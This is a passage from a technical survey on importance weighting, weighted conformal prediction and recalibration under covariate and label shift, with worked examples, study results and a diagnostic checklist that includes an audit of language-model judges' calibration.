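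Suppose the error of 9 in the example has weight 3 and everything else, including the new case, has weight 1, so the weights add up to 12. Errors up to 8 make up 8/12 of the total, or 67%, which is less than 80%. Including the error of 9 raises the share to 11/12, or 92%, so the half-width is now 9 instead of 8. If the new case also has weight 3, the total is 14 and all nine held-out errors together make up only 79% of it. The interval is then infinite, because no held-out error is large enough to reach 80%. This happens when the source contains too few cases like the new one.

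Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the intervals, so a domain classifier's odds can serve as weights without correction for sample sizes. Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. They fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, computed held-out errors on another quarter, and resampled the rest to create a shift. The nominal coverage was 90%. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of outcomes without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8% with the true weights and to 91.0% with weights from either logistic regression or a random forest.

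Logistic regression had an advantage here, because the shift had exactly the form it assumes. The random forest gave some inputs a probability of exactly 1, and therefore an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues clipped its outputs to between 0.01 and 0.99. The forest's intervals varied more in length and were sometimes much longer.

### Weighted recalibration of a forecast

The recalibration algorithm for regression can use weights in the same way. Its counting step finds the fraction of held-out cases whose value $u_t$, the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome, is at most $p$. Under covariate shift, the weighted fraction replaces it:

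$$\hat R_w(p) = \frac{\sum_t w(x_t)\,\mathbf 1[u_t\le p]}{\sum_t w(x_t)}.$$

*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) uses the same fraction with a general error score in place of $u_t$. With the true weights and unlimited data, the fraction equals the score's distribution in the target.

Suppose a shop's sales forecasts always give a standard deviation of 5, but the true standard deviation is 5 on ordinary days and 10 on holidays. The forecast 95% quantile then exceeds sales on 95% of ordinary days and 79.5% of holidays. If holidays make up 10% of the held-out days, the quantile exceeds sales on 93.5% of those days. If holidays make up half of the coming period, it will exceed sales on only 87.2% of days. The held-out days give this second percentage if each holiday is weighted by 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each ordinary day by 0.5/0.9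 = 0.56.

### The cost of wrong weights

Estimated weights $\hat w$ are the correct weights for some other target, whose density is proportional to $\hat w(x)\,p_s(x)$. Weighted conformal prediction guarantees coverage for this implied target. The coverage lost on the real one therefore depends on how far apart the two targets are. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measure this by total variation (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Covering the outcome is one such event, so

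$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\text{TV}(\text{target},\,\text{implied target}) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-E_s|w(X)-\hat w(X)|.$$

The weights must come from data separate from the held-out errors. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) had already bounded the loss of coverage by the average error of the weights. It uses treatment probabilities as weights to predict how a person would have fared under a different treatment.

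In the earlier example of smokers, intervals can lose coverage even if the domain classifier is calibrated. Older non-smokers make up 20% of the target and older smokers 60%, but weights based on age alone imply 40% for each. The total variation distance between the real and implied targets is 0.2, so for intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% the bound guarantees only 70%. The actual loss is at most 5 percentage points, because intervals that cover 90% of the implied target must cover at least 75% of the older smokers. If they cover exactly 75% of the older smokers and all of everyone else in the target, coverage of the real target is 85%. If they cover 95% of the older non-smokers and 85% of the older smokers, the loss is 0.2 × 10, or 2 percentage points.

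Mittal and Gupta also bound the loss using the domain classifier's training loss. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which its expected log loss exceeds the lowest possible value. With equal numbers of source and target inputs and outputs clipped to between $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$,

$$E_s|w(X)-\hat w(X)| \le \frac{\sqrt{2\Delta}}{\gamma}.$$

When $\gamma = 0.05$, the bound allows a drop of 28 percentage points for an excess log loss of 0.0001. It is proportional to $1/\gamma$ because it assumes every output is as close to 1 as clipping allows.

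Even the true weights can cause problems when some are very large. Wang and Goel describe a target that is almost identical to the source except for a few extra cases in a tiny region. For example, suppose 5% of the target consists of extra cases from a region that contains 0.01% of the source. The correct weight is 0.95 outside the region and about 501 inside it. If one of 1,000 held-out cases falls in the region, it carries about a third of the total weight and can determine the half-width by itself. Ignoring the shift would lower coverage by at most 5 points.

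Wang and Goel therefore cap the weights while estimating them and aim for higher coverage to compensate. In the example, a cap of 10 lowers the average weight over the source from 1 to 0.951. The capped weights are never above the true ones, so aiming for 0.9/0.951, or 94.6%, guarantees at least 90% coverage in the target. The user can estimate this adjustment because correct weights average 1, so any shortfall is the average weight the cap removed. The number of held-out cases needed for the guarantee depends on the cap instead of the largest true weight.

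### A robot's world model under a new policy

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after an action. A robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. If the model's errors are larger for some actions than for others, changing the policy can make the prediction sets too small, even though the network and the physics stay the same. As in off-policy evaluation, each state-action pair is weighted by how often it occurs under the new policy relative to the old one.

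Mittal and Gupta tested weighted conformal prediction on a released world model that predicts features of the next camera image, using 192 recorded steps of a real robot arm picking, pushing and folding objects. The error was the root-mean-square difference between predicted and actual features, and it correlated at 0.80 with the size of the arm's movement. They drew source steps mostly from small movements and target steps mostly from large ones, at four strengths of shift. Each of 50 repetitions used 500 source draws for calibration and 10,000 target draws for testing. The table shows coverage at a nominal 90%, and its last column gives the average radius of the prediction sets with learned weights.

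| Distance between source and target (TV) | Ordinary | True weights | Learned weights | Learned, clipped at 5 | Radius, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 1.183 |
| 0.246 | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 1.241 |
| 0.464 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 1.274 |
| 0.637 | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 1.281 |

At the strongest shift, learned weights recovered 35.9 percentage points of coverage but increased the radius by 36%, from 0.944 with ordinary conformal prediction to 1.281. Results were similar at other nominal levels. At the same shift, 80% sets had 31.6% coverage with ordinary calibration and 79.8% with learned weights.

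The implied target was within 0.9 percentage points of the real one in total variation, which guarantees coverage of at least 89.1%. The bound based on log loss guaranteed only 66.5% to 72.4%, depending on the shift. At the strongest shift, clipping the weights at 5 moved the implied target 18.7 points away from the real one. With this cap, aiming for higher coverage, as Wang and Goel do, could not have guaranteed 90%, because the required level would have exceeded 100%.

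The experiment shows that weighting works when the weights are good, but they were easy to estimate here. The shift depended only on the size of the movement, and the domain classifier received that variable in the form that logistic regression assumes. In a real deployment, the classifier would have to find the relevant differences among images and actions. No robot ran a new policy, and the calibration and test draws came from the same 192 steps. The guarantee also covers only one step ahead, and errors can accumulate over longer predictions.

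### Sets under label shift

For a classifier, conformal prediction outputs a set of labels. Label shift can reduce its coverage if some classes are harder than others. Suppose a set containing only the top label includes the true label for 98% of negatives and 82% of positives. Coverage is 90% when the classes are equally common, but it falls to about 85% when 80% of the target cases are positive.

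Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, correct prediction sets for label shift by weighting each held-out case according to its class. A label's score is the total probability of the labels that the classifier considers more likely, plus a random fraction of the label's own probability. The prediction set contains every label whose score is at most a threshold, which is a weighted quantile of the held-out scores. The new case's weight depends on its unknown label, so the method tries each label in turn with that label's weight, and the threshold can differ between labels.

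The coverage guarantee is exact if the true class weights are used, but holds only in the limit of large samples if the weights are estimated. In a test on wine quality ratings, the three classes changed from 10%, 40% and 50% of the data to 40%, 50% and 10%. Prediction sets with the true weights closely matched the nominal coverage. Sets with weights estimated from a confusion matrix did slightly worse, but still better than unweighted sets.

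Using a separate threshold for each class removes the need for class weights. If the sets include the correct label for 90% of the held-out cases in every class, changing the class proportions does not change the coverage. This guarantee is exact, and it is stronger because it holds within each class. However, the sets are usually larger when classes overlap, and each class needs its own held-out cases. At 90% coverage, a class with fewer than nine held-out cases has to be included in every set.

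With only two classes, a set that contains both labels is not informative, so Podkopaev and Ramdas also adapt histogram binning to label shift. They use the class weights to adjust the label frequencies in each bin. They show that this can multiply the error in a bin's frequencies by up to twice the ratio of the largest to the smallest weight, which is 8 for weights of 0.4 and 1.6. Any error in the weights themselves adds to this.

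Choi (2026), in *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift*, studies prediction sets for numerical outcomes. A typical application is drug discovery, where training data contain mostly highly active compounds but the predictions must cover a whole chemical library. The method starts from a Bayesian model's predictive distribution and includes in the set every outcome whose density is above a threshold. Choi simulated shifts in which the weight of an outcome $y$ is proportional to $e^{\beta y}$. With five input variables and 2,000 training cases, the coverage of unweighted sets fell from 90% to 83.9% at the strongest shift. Coverage stayed at about 90% for all weighted versions, whatever density they used to rank outcomes.

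The choice of density affected the width of the intervals. Adjusting the model's predictions for the shift gave the narrowest intervals in the simpler setting. With 50 variables and 50 training cases, adjusting the model's parameters worked better and made the intervals up to 43% narrower at the same coverage. In the simpler setting, adjusting the parameters moves the predictions away from the correct centre even with unlimited training data, but coverage still holds because the weighted quantile widens the intervals to compensate. All these results come from synthetic data with a known $\beta$. Choi also leaves out the new case's weight, which makes little difference with 2,000 held-out cases.

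### Avoiding the ratio in high dimensions

Estimating importance weights for images is much harder than for five variables. Knowing what caused the shift sometimes helps. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of predicting life expectancy from genetic measurements when the mix of ancestries has changed. If the distribution of genes within each ancestry group has not changed, the weight depends only on ancestry, and there is no need to compare high-dimensional genetic distributions.

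*KMM-CP* (2026) replaces the domain classifier with kernel mean matching, which chooses weights so that many functions of the input have the same average over the weighted source data as over the target data. It also caps every weight, because a small error in a classifier's probability can produce a very large weight where source data are scarce.

Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid estimating the weights altogether. They learn a threshold $h(x)$ for the error score $S$ that can vary with the input, by minimising the quantile loss on labelled source data. If $h$ minimises this loss over a linear family of functions, adding a small multiple of any function $g$ in the family cannot lower it. This implies

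$$E_s\big[g(X)\,\big(\mathbf 1[S\le h(X)]-(1-\alpha)\big)\big]=0.$$

If the family contains the true weight $w$, the equation holds for $g = w$, and by the importance-weighting identity, coverage in the target is exactly $1-\alpha$. This holds even if we don't know which function in the family is the weight. The same reasoning gives the guarantee for multicalibrated predictors in the previous section.

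A family large enough to contain the weight $w$ can easily overfit. Joshi and colleagues therefore add a penalty, $\lambda E_s[(\beta h(X)-w(X))^2]$, that pulls a multiple of the threshold, $\beta h$, towards $w$. Unlabelled inputs from the source and the target are enough to estimate this penalty up to a constant, as when learning the density ratio directly. The multiplier $\lambda$ should be larger when unlabelled data are plentiful compared with labelled data. With unlimited data, coverage falls short of $1-\alpha$ by at most the root-mean-square distance between $w$ and the nearest function in the family, so the method still depends on the family approximating $w$ well.

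Joshi and colleagues tested it on microscope images of cells that had received one of 1,339 genetic treatments. The images came from 51 laboratory experiments that differed in lighting and cell shape. A network trained on 37 of the experiments predicted the treatment, and each of the other 14 served in turn as the target. The table shows the average distance between actual coverage and the nominal 90%.

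| Method | Average deviation, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 5.36 |
| Protection against the worst case among nearby distributions | 5.25 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 4.03 |
| Doubly robust method | 2.62 |
| Joshi and colleagues | 1.56 |

Weights from a logistic regression on the network's features removed only a quarter of the deviation, while the new method removed about 70% with sets of similar size. This result is less favourable to weighted conformal prediction than that of the robot study, and is probably a better guide to how it performs on images. The new method also came closer to the nominal coverage than the alternatives when predicting crime rates in US communities from 127 variables.

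### What average coverage does not promise

These guarantees concern coverage averaged over the whole target, except for the one with a threshold for each class. In the shop example, half of the coming days are holidays, and the weighted 90% interval extends about 13.1 on each side of the forecast. It contains 99% of outcomes on ordinary days but only 81% on holidays, even though the weights are exactly right, because they only correct the mix of days. If the shop has enough held-out holidays, it can calibrate the two kinds of day separately, which gives half-widths of 8.2 on ordinary days and 16.4 on holidays, with 90% coverage on both.

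This works only for groups identified in advance. Tibshirani and colleagues note that requiring correct coverage at every input, for every distribution, is far too strong. They suggest giving more weight to held-out cases near the input of interest, which yields an approximate local guarantee. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) bounds the coverage error within groups, and under covariate shift the bound has an extra term that depends on the size of the density ratio. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether their method can guarantee coverage for groups without estimating the ratio.

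The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of held-out cases, so coverage can be consistently lower with a particular set. *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (Vejling, Mazoyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that approximates this variation using the effective sample size. For the strongest shift in the robot study, where weighting reduced the effective sample size from 500 to about 73, the formula gives a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points around 90% coverage, compared with 1.3 without weights.

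Vejling and colleagues study organisations, such as hospitals, that calibrate prediction sets together without sharing their data. Some earlier methods guaranteed coverage only on average across the participants, so coverage at any one hospital could be too low or too high. Their method weights each participant's held-out errors to match the hospital that will use the sets, and it guarantees coverage for that hospital when the samples are large.

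## When estimated weights fail

Weighting changes how much each labelled source case counts but adds no new cases. If few source cases resemble those in the target, even exactly correct weights give a poor estimate.

### How overlap limits the effective sample

Suppose an input is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 in the source and $d$ in the target. The importance weight is then $w(x) = \exp(dx - d^2/2)$. Over the source, it has a mean of 1 and a mean square of $e^{d^2}$. In a large sample, the effective sample size is therefore the real size multiplied by

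$$\frac{(E_s[w])^2}{E_s[w^2]} = e^{-d^2}.$$

The table applies this to 10,000 source cases. The last column gives the probability that the best possible domain classifier scores a random target case above a random source case.

| Distance $d$ | Effective share | Effective sample size | Source cases above the target's mean | Correct ranking by the domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 3,679 | 1,587 | 76% |
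| 2 | 1.8% | 183 | 228 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1.2 | 13 | 98% |

At $d = 3$, about 13 source cases have to represent half of the target. The domain classifier in this example is perfectly calibrated, so recalibrating it cannot help.

Small shifts in many inputs add up. For independent inputs, $d^2$ is the sum of the squared shifts, so sixteen inputs that each shift by half a standard deviation give $d = 2$.

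The effective sample size computed from a sample's weights can be much higher than the formula gives. At $d = 3$, the mean squared weight depends mostly on source cases near $x = 6$, which a sample of 10,000 almost never contains, so the computed value is typically a few dozen instead of 1.2. A low computed value clearly signals a problem, but a high one doesn't rule one out.

Very large weights are not always a problem. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a source uniform between 0 and 1 and a target with density $-\log x$. The weight grows without limit near 0, but its mean square is only 2, so the effective sample size is half the actual sample size.

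### When the source lacks part of the target

The importance-weighting identity fails if some target cases could never occur in the source, because the weighted loss leaves those cases out. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the weighted loss is then always lower than the true target loss if the loss is always positive, as log loss is for a network with finite logits.

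Suppose 30% of the target lies in such a region, and a model's average loss is 0.5 there and 0.1 elsewhere. The true target loss is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22, but the weighted source loss is 0.07. Dividing by the sum of the weights raises it to 0.10, which is still less than half the true value.

Fang and colleagues propose a method that needs some labelled target data. They train a model to recognise inputs that resemble the source and use it to split the labelled target cases into two groups. They use the cases that resemble the source to estimate weights for the source data, and add the others directly to the training set. In one illustration, the source covers two of the four squares in a grid, and there is one labelled target case in each square. Ordinary weighting still works if the boundary learned from the two source squares happens to be correct in the other two. It fails completely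 when the labels in the missing squares follow a different pattern, but the new method still works.

### What clipping, flattening and averaging cost

When the source covers the target only thinly, engineers usually accept some bias to reduce noise. The normal example with $d = 2$ shows how much bias this adds. The table gives the estimate of the target's mean that unlimited data would produce when the weights are divided by their sum. The correct value is 2.

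| Weights | Estimated target mean | Effective share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 100% |
| Square root of the correct weights | 1.00 | 37% |
| Correct weights clipped at 10 | 1.56 | 15% |
| Correct weights | 2.00 | 1.8% |

Clipping increases the effective sample size about eightfold but leaves 22% of the shift uncorrected. Flattening, which raises the weights to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, is equivalent here to weighting toward a target distribution with mean $\lambda d$. At the same effective share of 15%, flattening would give an estimate of 1.37, so clipping is better in this example.

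The best power depends on how large the shift is, how noisy the labels are and how well the model fits, none of which is fully known. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) therefore fit a linear regression at several powers and average the predictions, using the data to decide how much each fit counts. They prove that if the linear model is wrong, their average becomes as good as the best possible average of these fits as the amount of data grows. If the linear model is right, weighting only adds noise, and a version of the method with a suitable penalty relies almost entirely on the fits with little or no weighting. These results cover least-squares regression with a fixed number of inputs, not neural networks.

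Dividing the weights by their sum, known as self-normalisation, removes any error in their overall scale. It introduces a bias in small samples, because the numerator and denominator are both random, but this bias usually vanishes as the sample grows. Self-normalisation cannot make up for missing cases, since a weighted average never exceeds the largest value in the sample. With 100 source cases and $d = 3$, there is an 87% chance that no source case exceeds the target's mean of 3, in which case the estimate of that mean must be too low.

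Bagging reduces noise in the domain classifier. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, use it to detect anomalies, such as malignant tumours among benign ones. They repeatedly draw equal numbers of source and target inputs, train a classifier on each draw, and take the geometric mean of the resulting weights. If four classifiers give an input weights of 1, 1, 1 and 100, the geometric mean is 3.2, while the ordinary mean is 25.75. The geometric mean limits the influence of a single extreme output, but it also lowers the weight when that output is right. They then clip the weights at their 5th and 95th percentiles.

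Even these stabilised weights made anomalies harder to find. The method gives each new case a p-value, which is the weighted share of normal cases that look at least as unusual, counting the new case itself. With 99 normal cases of weight 1, a new case of weight 1 can have a p-value as low as 1/100. The p-value of a new case of weight 10 cannot fall below 10/109, or about 0.09, however unusual the case is. On a set of breast tumour measurements with 178 training cases, the unweighted method found 28% of the anomalies and the weighted method found none. Replacing the counts with a smooth curve raised these figures to 39% and 35%, but removed the guarantee for finite samples.

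Hennhöfer and Preisach split their data at random, so there was little shift to correct, and their comparison mainly shows how much unnecessary weighting worsens results. Because they used the same bagged weights throughout, the comparison does not show how much bagging helped.

### Breaking a large shift into steps

When source and target are easy to tell apart, most of the domain classifier's outputs are close to 0 or 1, where even a large relative error in the weight barely changes the log loss. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls this the density-chasm problem.

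Its solution is to create intermediate datasets between the two distributions and multiply the ratios of neighbouring ones:

$$\frac{p_0(x)}{p_m(x)} = \frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\cdot\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}(x)}{p_m(x)}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the target, $p_m$ is the source, and a separate model estimates each factor. In the normal example, a distance of 3 becomes six steps of 0.5. Neighbouring distributions then overlap well, with an effective share of 78% at each step. But errors in the factors multiply, so if all six are 2% too high, the weight is 13% too high.

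Telescoping improves the estimate of the ratio but adds no labelled source cases. At $d = 3$, the effective share is still 0.01%, even if every factor is estimated exactly.

*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) observes that passing both datasets through an invertible network before estimating the ratio cannot bring their distributions closer. It estimates the ratio with multinomial logistic regression, which classifies among several distributions at once. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) shows that, even with intermediate steps, the ratio can remain ill-defined if the source and target data barely overlap. It adds random noise to the intermediate data and proves that the noisy data cover at least as large a region. This may stabilise the estimated ratio, but predicting what happens in regions the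 source data miss still requires labels from those regions.

### Theory for unbounded ratios

Much of the theory of importance weighting assumes that the weights have an upper limit or that someone knows them exactly. Liu and colleagues drop both assumptions. They first estimate the relative density ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of source and target:

$$\phi(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\alpha\,w(x) + 1-\alpha}.$$

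This ratio never exceeds $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1/2$, weights of 9 and 99 become 1.80 and 1.98. Liu and colleagues cap the estimate of $\phi$ and then convert the capped value back into a weight.

With $\alpha = 1/2$, $\phi$ is exactly twice the probability that a domain classifier should output when trained on equally many samples from each domain. Converting $\phi$ to a weight is therefore just as sensitive to errors near the maximum as converting that probability. Raising $\phi$ from 1.98 to 1.99 changes the weight from 99 to 199. The cap limits this error but adds bias, so it has to rise with the sample size for the bias to eventually disappear.

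The estimated weights provably converge to the true ones if the ratio is smooth enough and some moment $E_s[w^m]$ with $m > 4$ is finite. But the error bound depends on the size of this moment, so the guarantee can require an impractical amount of data. In the normal example with $d = 3$, the fourth moment is $e^{54}$, or about 3 × 10²³, and higher moments are even larger.

Learning the ratio also takes more data than learning the prediction. For the least smooth ratios the theory allows, the number of unlabelled inputs should grow as the square of the number of labelled cases. Liu and colleagues leave open how to remove the bias remaining in finite samples.

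### Why large networks can ignore the weights

Correct weights can also have no effect on a network trained with them. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using weights that ranged from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the share of test images the network classified as dogs.

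The networks also mostly agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values. The 82% figure is based on majority votes over nine networks, which raises agreement somewhat. The effect of the weights also faded for a language model trained to recognise paraphrases, but only after more than 100 passes through the training data. Engineers typically stop after three or four.

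A large network can classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't have to get some examples wrong to get others right. It can then keep lowering its log loss by making all its logits larger. For a confident correct prediction, the loss is about $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin by which the logits favour the correct class. Giving an example a weight of 100 therefore has the same effect on its loss as reducing its margin by $\log 100 \approx 4.6$, which hardly matters once the margins are in the hundreds.

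*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this effect. For linear classifiers, training converges to the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class, whatever the weights. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives an intuitive explanation. A weight of 3 has the same effect as including an example three times, and copies of an example do not move this boundary.

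Researchers have found several ways to restore the effect:

- Stop early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on two digits with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, it had learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it was learning all the distinctions at a similar pace by step 70. In their simplified model, both versions end up at the same solution.
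- Penalise large network parameters, which stops the logits from growing indefinitely. Byrd and Lipton found that this restored some of the effect, while dropout did not. The strength of the correction then depends on the penalty as well as the weights, and they knew of no principled way to choose it.
- Leave out some examples of the less important class instead of weighting. This changed the predictions in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, but it discards data.
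- Change the loss. Wang and colleagues use one that falls like $1/m^\alpha$ instead of $e^{-m}$. With $\alpha = 1$, an example of weight 100 needs a margin 100 times as large to reach the same loss, however large the margins become. This raised test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted log loss.
- Retrain only the last layer, which often has too few parameters to fit every example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights still work in this case but may have to be larger than usual.

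Stromberg and colleagues derive the weight that gives two classes equal error rates, assuming squared loss and normally distributed features. If the rare class makes up a share $\pi$ of the data, and $\delta$ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, the weight is

$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}.$$

With $\pi = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the weight needed to make the error rates equal is 7 instead of the usual 4. If $\delta$ exceeds $2\pi$, no weight is large enough.

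These remedies are meant to improve accuracy. Weights larger than the true ratio generally distort the network's probabilities, so an engineer who needs probabilities should recalibrate afterwards. Weighted recalibration is less prone to the problem, because a map with one or two parameters can rarely fit every label.

### An audit of language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers and act on the judge's stated confidence. Afrin and Shihab tested whether a recalibration map fitted on one task still works on another. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and returns its estimate of the probability that the model's answer is correct.

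The main experiment used eight open judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters and eight domains, including mathematics, code, summarisation and reading comprehension. Each judge gave 8 × 7 = 56 transfers from one domain to another, or 448 for the eight judges. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters added 224 transfers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56. Repeating the main experiment with answers from a second model brought the total to 1,176 transfers across 13 judges.

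Afrin and Shihab first checked their weighting method on artificial shifts built from the judges' real scores. In one, the true rate of correct answers was 75% for low scores and 25% for high ones, a pattern their version of Platt scaling cannot represent. The source contained mostly high scores and the target mostly low ones, so the best map for the source was wrong for the target. The table gives the target Brier score for this artificial shift, three others and the natural transfers.

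| Shift | Unweighted Platt scaling | Estimated correction | Correction with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift built to need weighting | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Changed relation between score and correctness | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Natural change of task | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

The estimated correction is importance weighting in every row except label shift, which uses the expectation-maximisation method of Saerens and colleagues. Weighting worked when it was needed and the source covered the target, but it had no effect on natural changes of task.

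A high effective sample size does not show that the source and target overlap, because it measures only how much the weights vary. The natural transfers had a median effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24, even though the domain classifier, a logistic regression on the words of the questions, typically separated the source texts from the target texts perfectly. When all source texts look about equally unlike the target, they all get about the same weight. If every weight were close to 0.01, the missing overlap would be obvious, because the weights should average 1. Dividing the weights by their mean makes them all close to 1 and hides this sign. A classifier that has learned nothing also gives every text the same weight, so its effective sample size is perfect too.

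Afrin and Shihab conclude that source and target do not overlap in this representation of the text, and make no claim about other representations. Perfect separation is weak evidence on its own, because they computed the weights for the same 40 texts they had used to train the domain classifier. With many more word features than texts, a classifier can often separate even two samples from the same distribution. Still, mathematics problems and coding tasks would probably be easy to tell apart in any case.

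The next table compares recalibration methods on the natural transfers. For each of the two models that wrote the answers, it gives the average change in Brier score and the share of transfers that recalibration made worse.

| Method | Change, first model | Made worse | Change, second model | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, source labels | −0.052 | 34% | −0.058 | 24% |
| Platt scaling, weighted source labels | −0.052 | 34% | −0.067 | 23% |
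| Label-shift correction | +0.023 | 49% | +0.043 | 59% |
| Temperature scaling, source labels | −0.147 | 13% | −0.143 | 8% |
| Temperature scaling, labels from the seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% | −0.152 | 9% |
| Platt scaling, 16 target labels | −0.136 | 12% | −0.102 | 11% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% | −0.155 | 5% |

Label-shift correction was the only method that made results worse on average, because changing the task changes much more than the proportion of correct answers. Temperature scaling with 16 target labels did best, but most of its gain came from the choice of map. Temperature scaling without target labels did nearly as well, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

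The gain also reflects how poor the original scores were. The average Brier score on the first model's answers was 0.414 before recalibration and 0.243 after the best method, while a judge that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. A high temperature moves every score towards 0.5, which may account for much of the improvement.

Stronger judges had less room for improvement. Judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an original Brier score of 0.299, which Platt scaling on source labels worsened by 0.018 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an original score of 0.232. Platt scaling worsened it by 0.052 with source labels but improved it by 0.052 with 16 target labels.

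Afrin and Shihab also tested whether the difference in accuracy between two domains predicts that recalibration will fail. The correlation was 0.25 for the first model's answers (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.55) and 0.09 for the second's. Accuracy is not enough because it can stay the same when calibration fails. Suppose a judge outputs 0.25 and 0.75 equally often and is calibrated on the source. If the true rates are reversed in the target, half of the answers are correct in both domains, but every output in the target is wrong by 0.5.

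A large gap between accuracy and average confidence proves miscalibration, and Afrin and Shihab base a statistical test on this. The test raised no false alarms, but even with 1,024 labels from each domain, it detected only 13% of the badly calibrated maps. Sixteen labels were more useful for fitting a temperature than for running the test.

The study is small for the number of transfers it reports. Each domain has only 40 items, 24 of them for testing, and the same items recur in many transfers. Models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters generated all the answers, and most of the judges were also small. In two domains, the correct labels depend partly on word overlap with a reference answer. The weighting result comes from a single type of domain classifier, so it might change with a better representation of the texts.

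### Finding the cause of a failure

Afrin and Shihab point out that a failure of estimated weights does not prove that the relation between inputs and labels has changed. The following order of checks separates the main causes:

1. Check for missing overlap. Train the domain classifier on part of the data and score the rest. If many target inputs score higher than every source input, the source has nothing to represent them. An average weight far below 1, before any rescaling, points the same way. Recalibration cannot correct this. The engineer needs labels from the missing region, or a representation in which the samples overlap and covariate shift still holds.
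2. Check the estimated ratio with the test of Cranmer and colleagues. If a new classifier can tell the weighted source data from the target data on held-out inputs, although the samples overlap, the weights are wrong. Testing the whole method on an artificial shift with known weights can reveal errors in the implementation. Better features, recalibration of the domain classifier or telescoping may help.
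3. Check for too few samples. Compute the effective sample size and the share of the total weight that the largest few weights carry, then repeat the analysis on resampled data. If the results vary widely, clip or flatten the weights, or collect more source labels. Nearly equal weights are reassuring only if the source and target inputs are hard to tell apart.
4. Check for a changed label rule. Unlabelled data cannot reveal one, so label a random sample of target cases and compare the outcomes with the weighted estimate. If a clear difference remains after the other checks, the relation between the recorded inputs and the label has probably changed, and the model needs recalibration on target labels. With 16 labels and a true rate near 50%, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points, so only differences of about 25 points stand out. With 400 labels, differences of about 5 points do.
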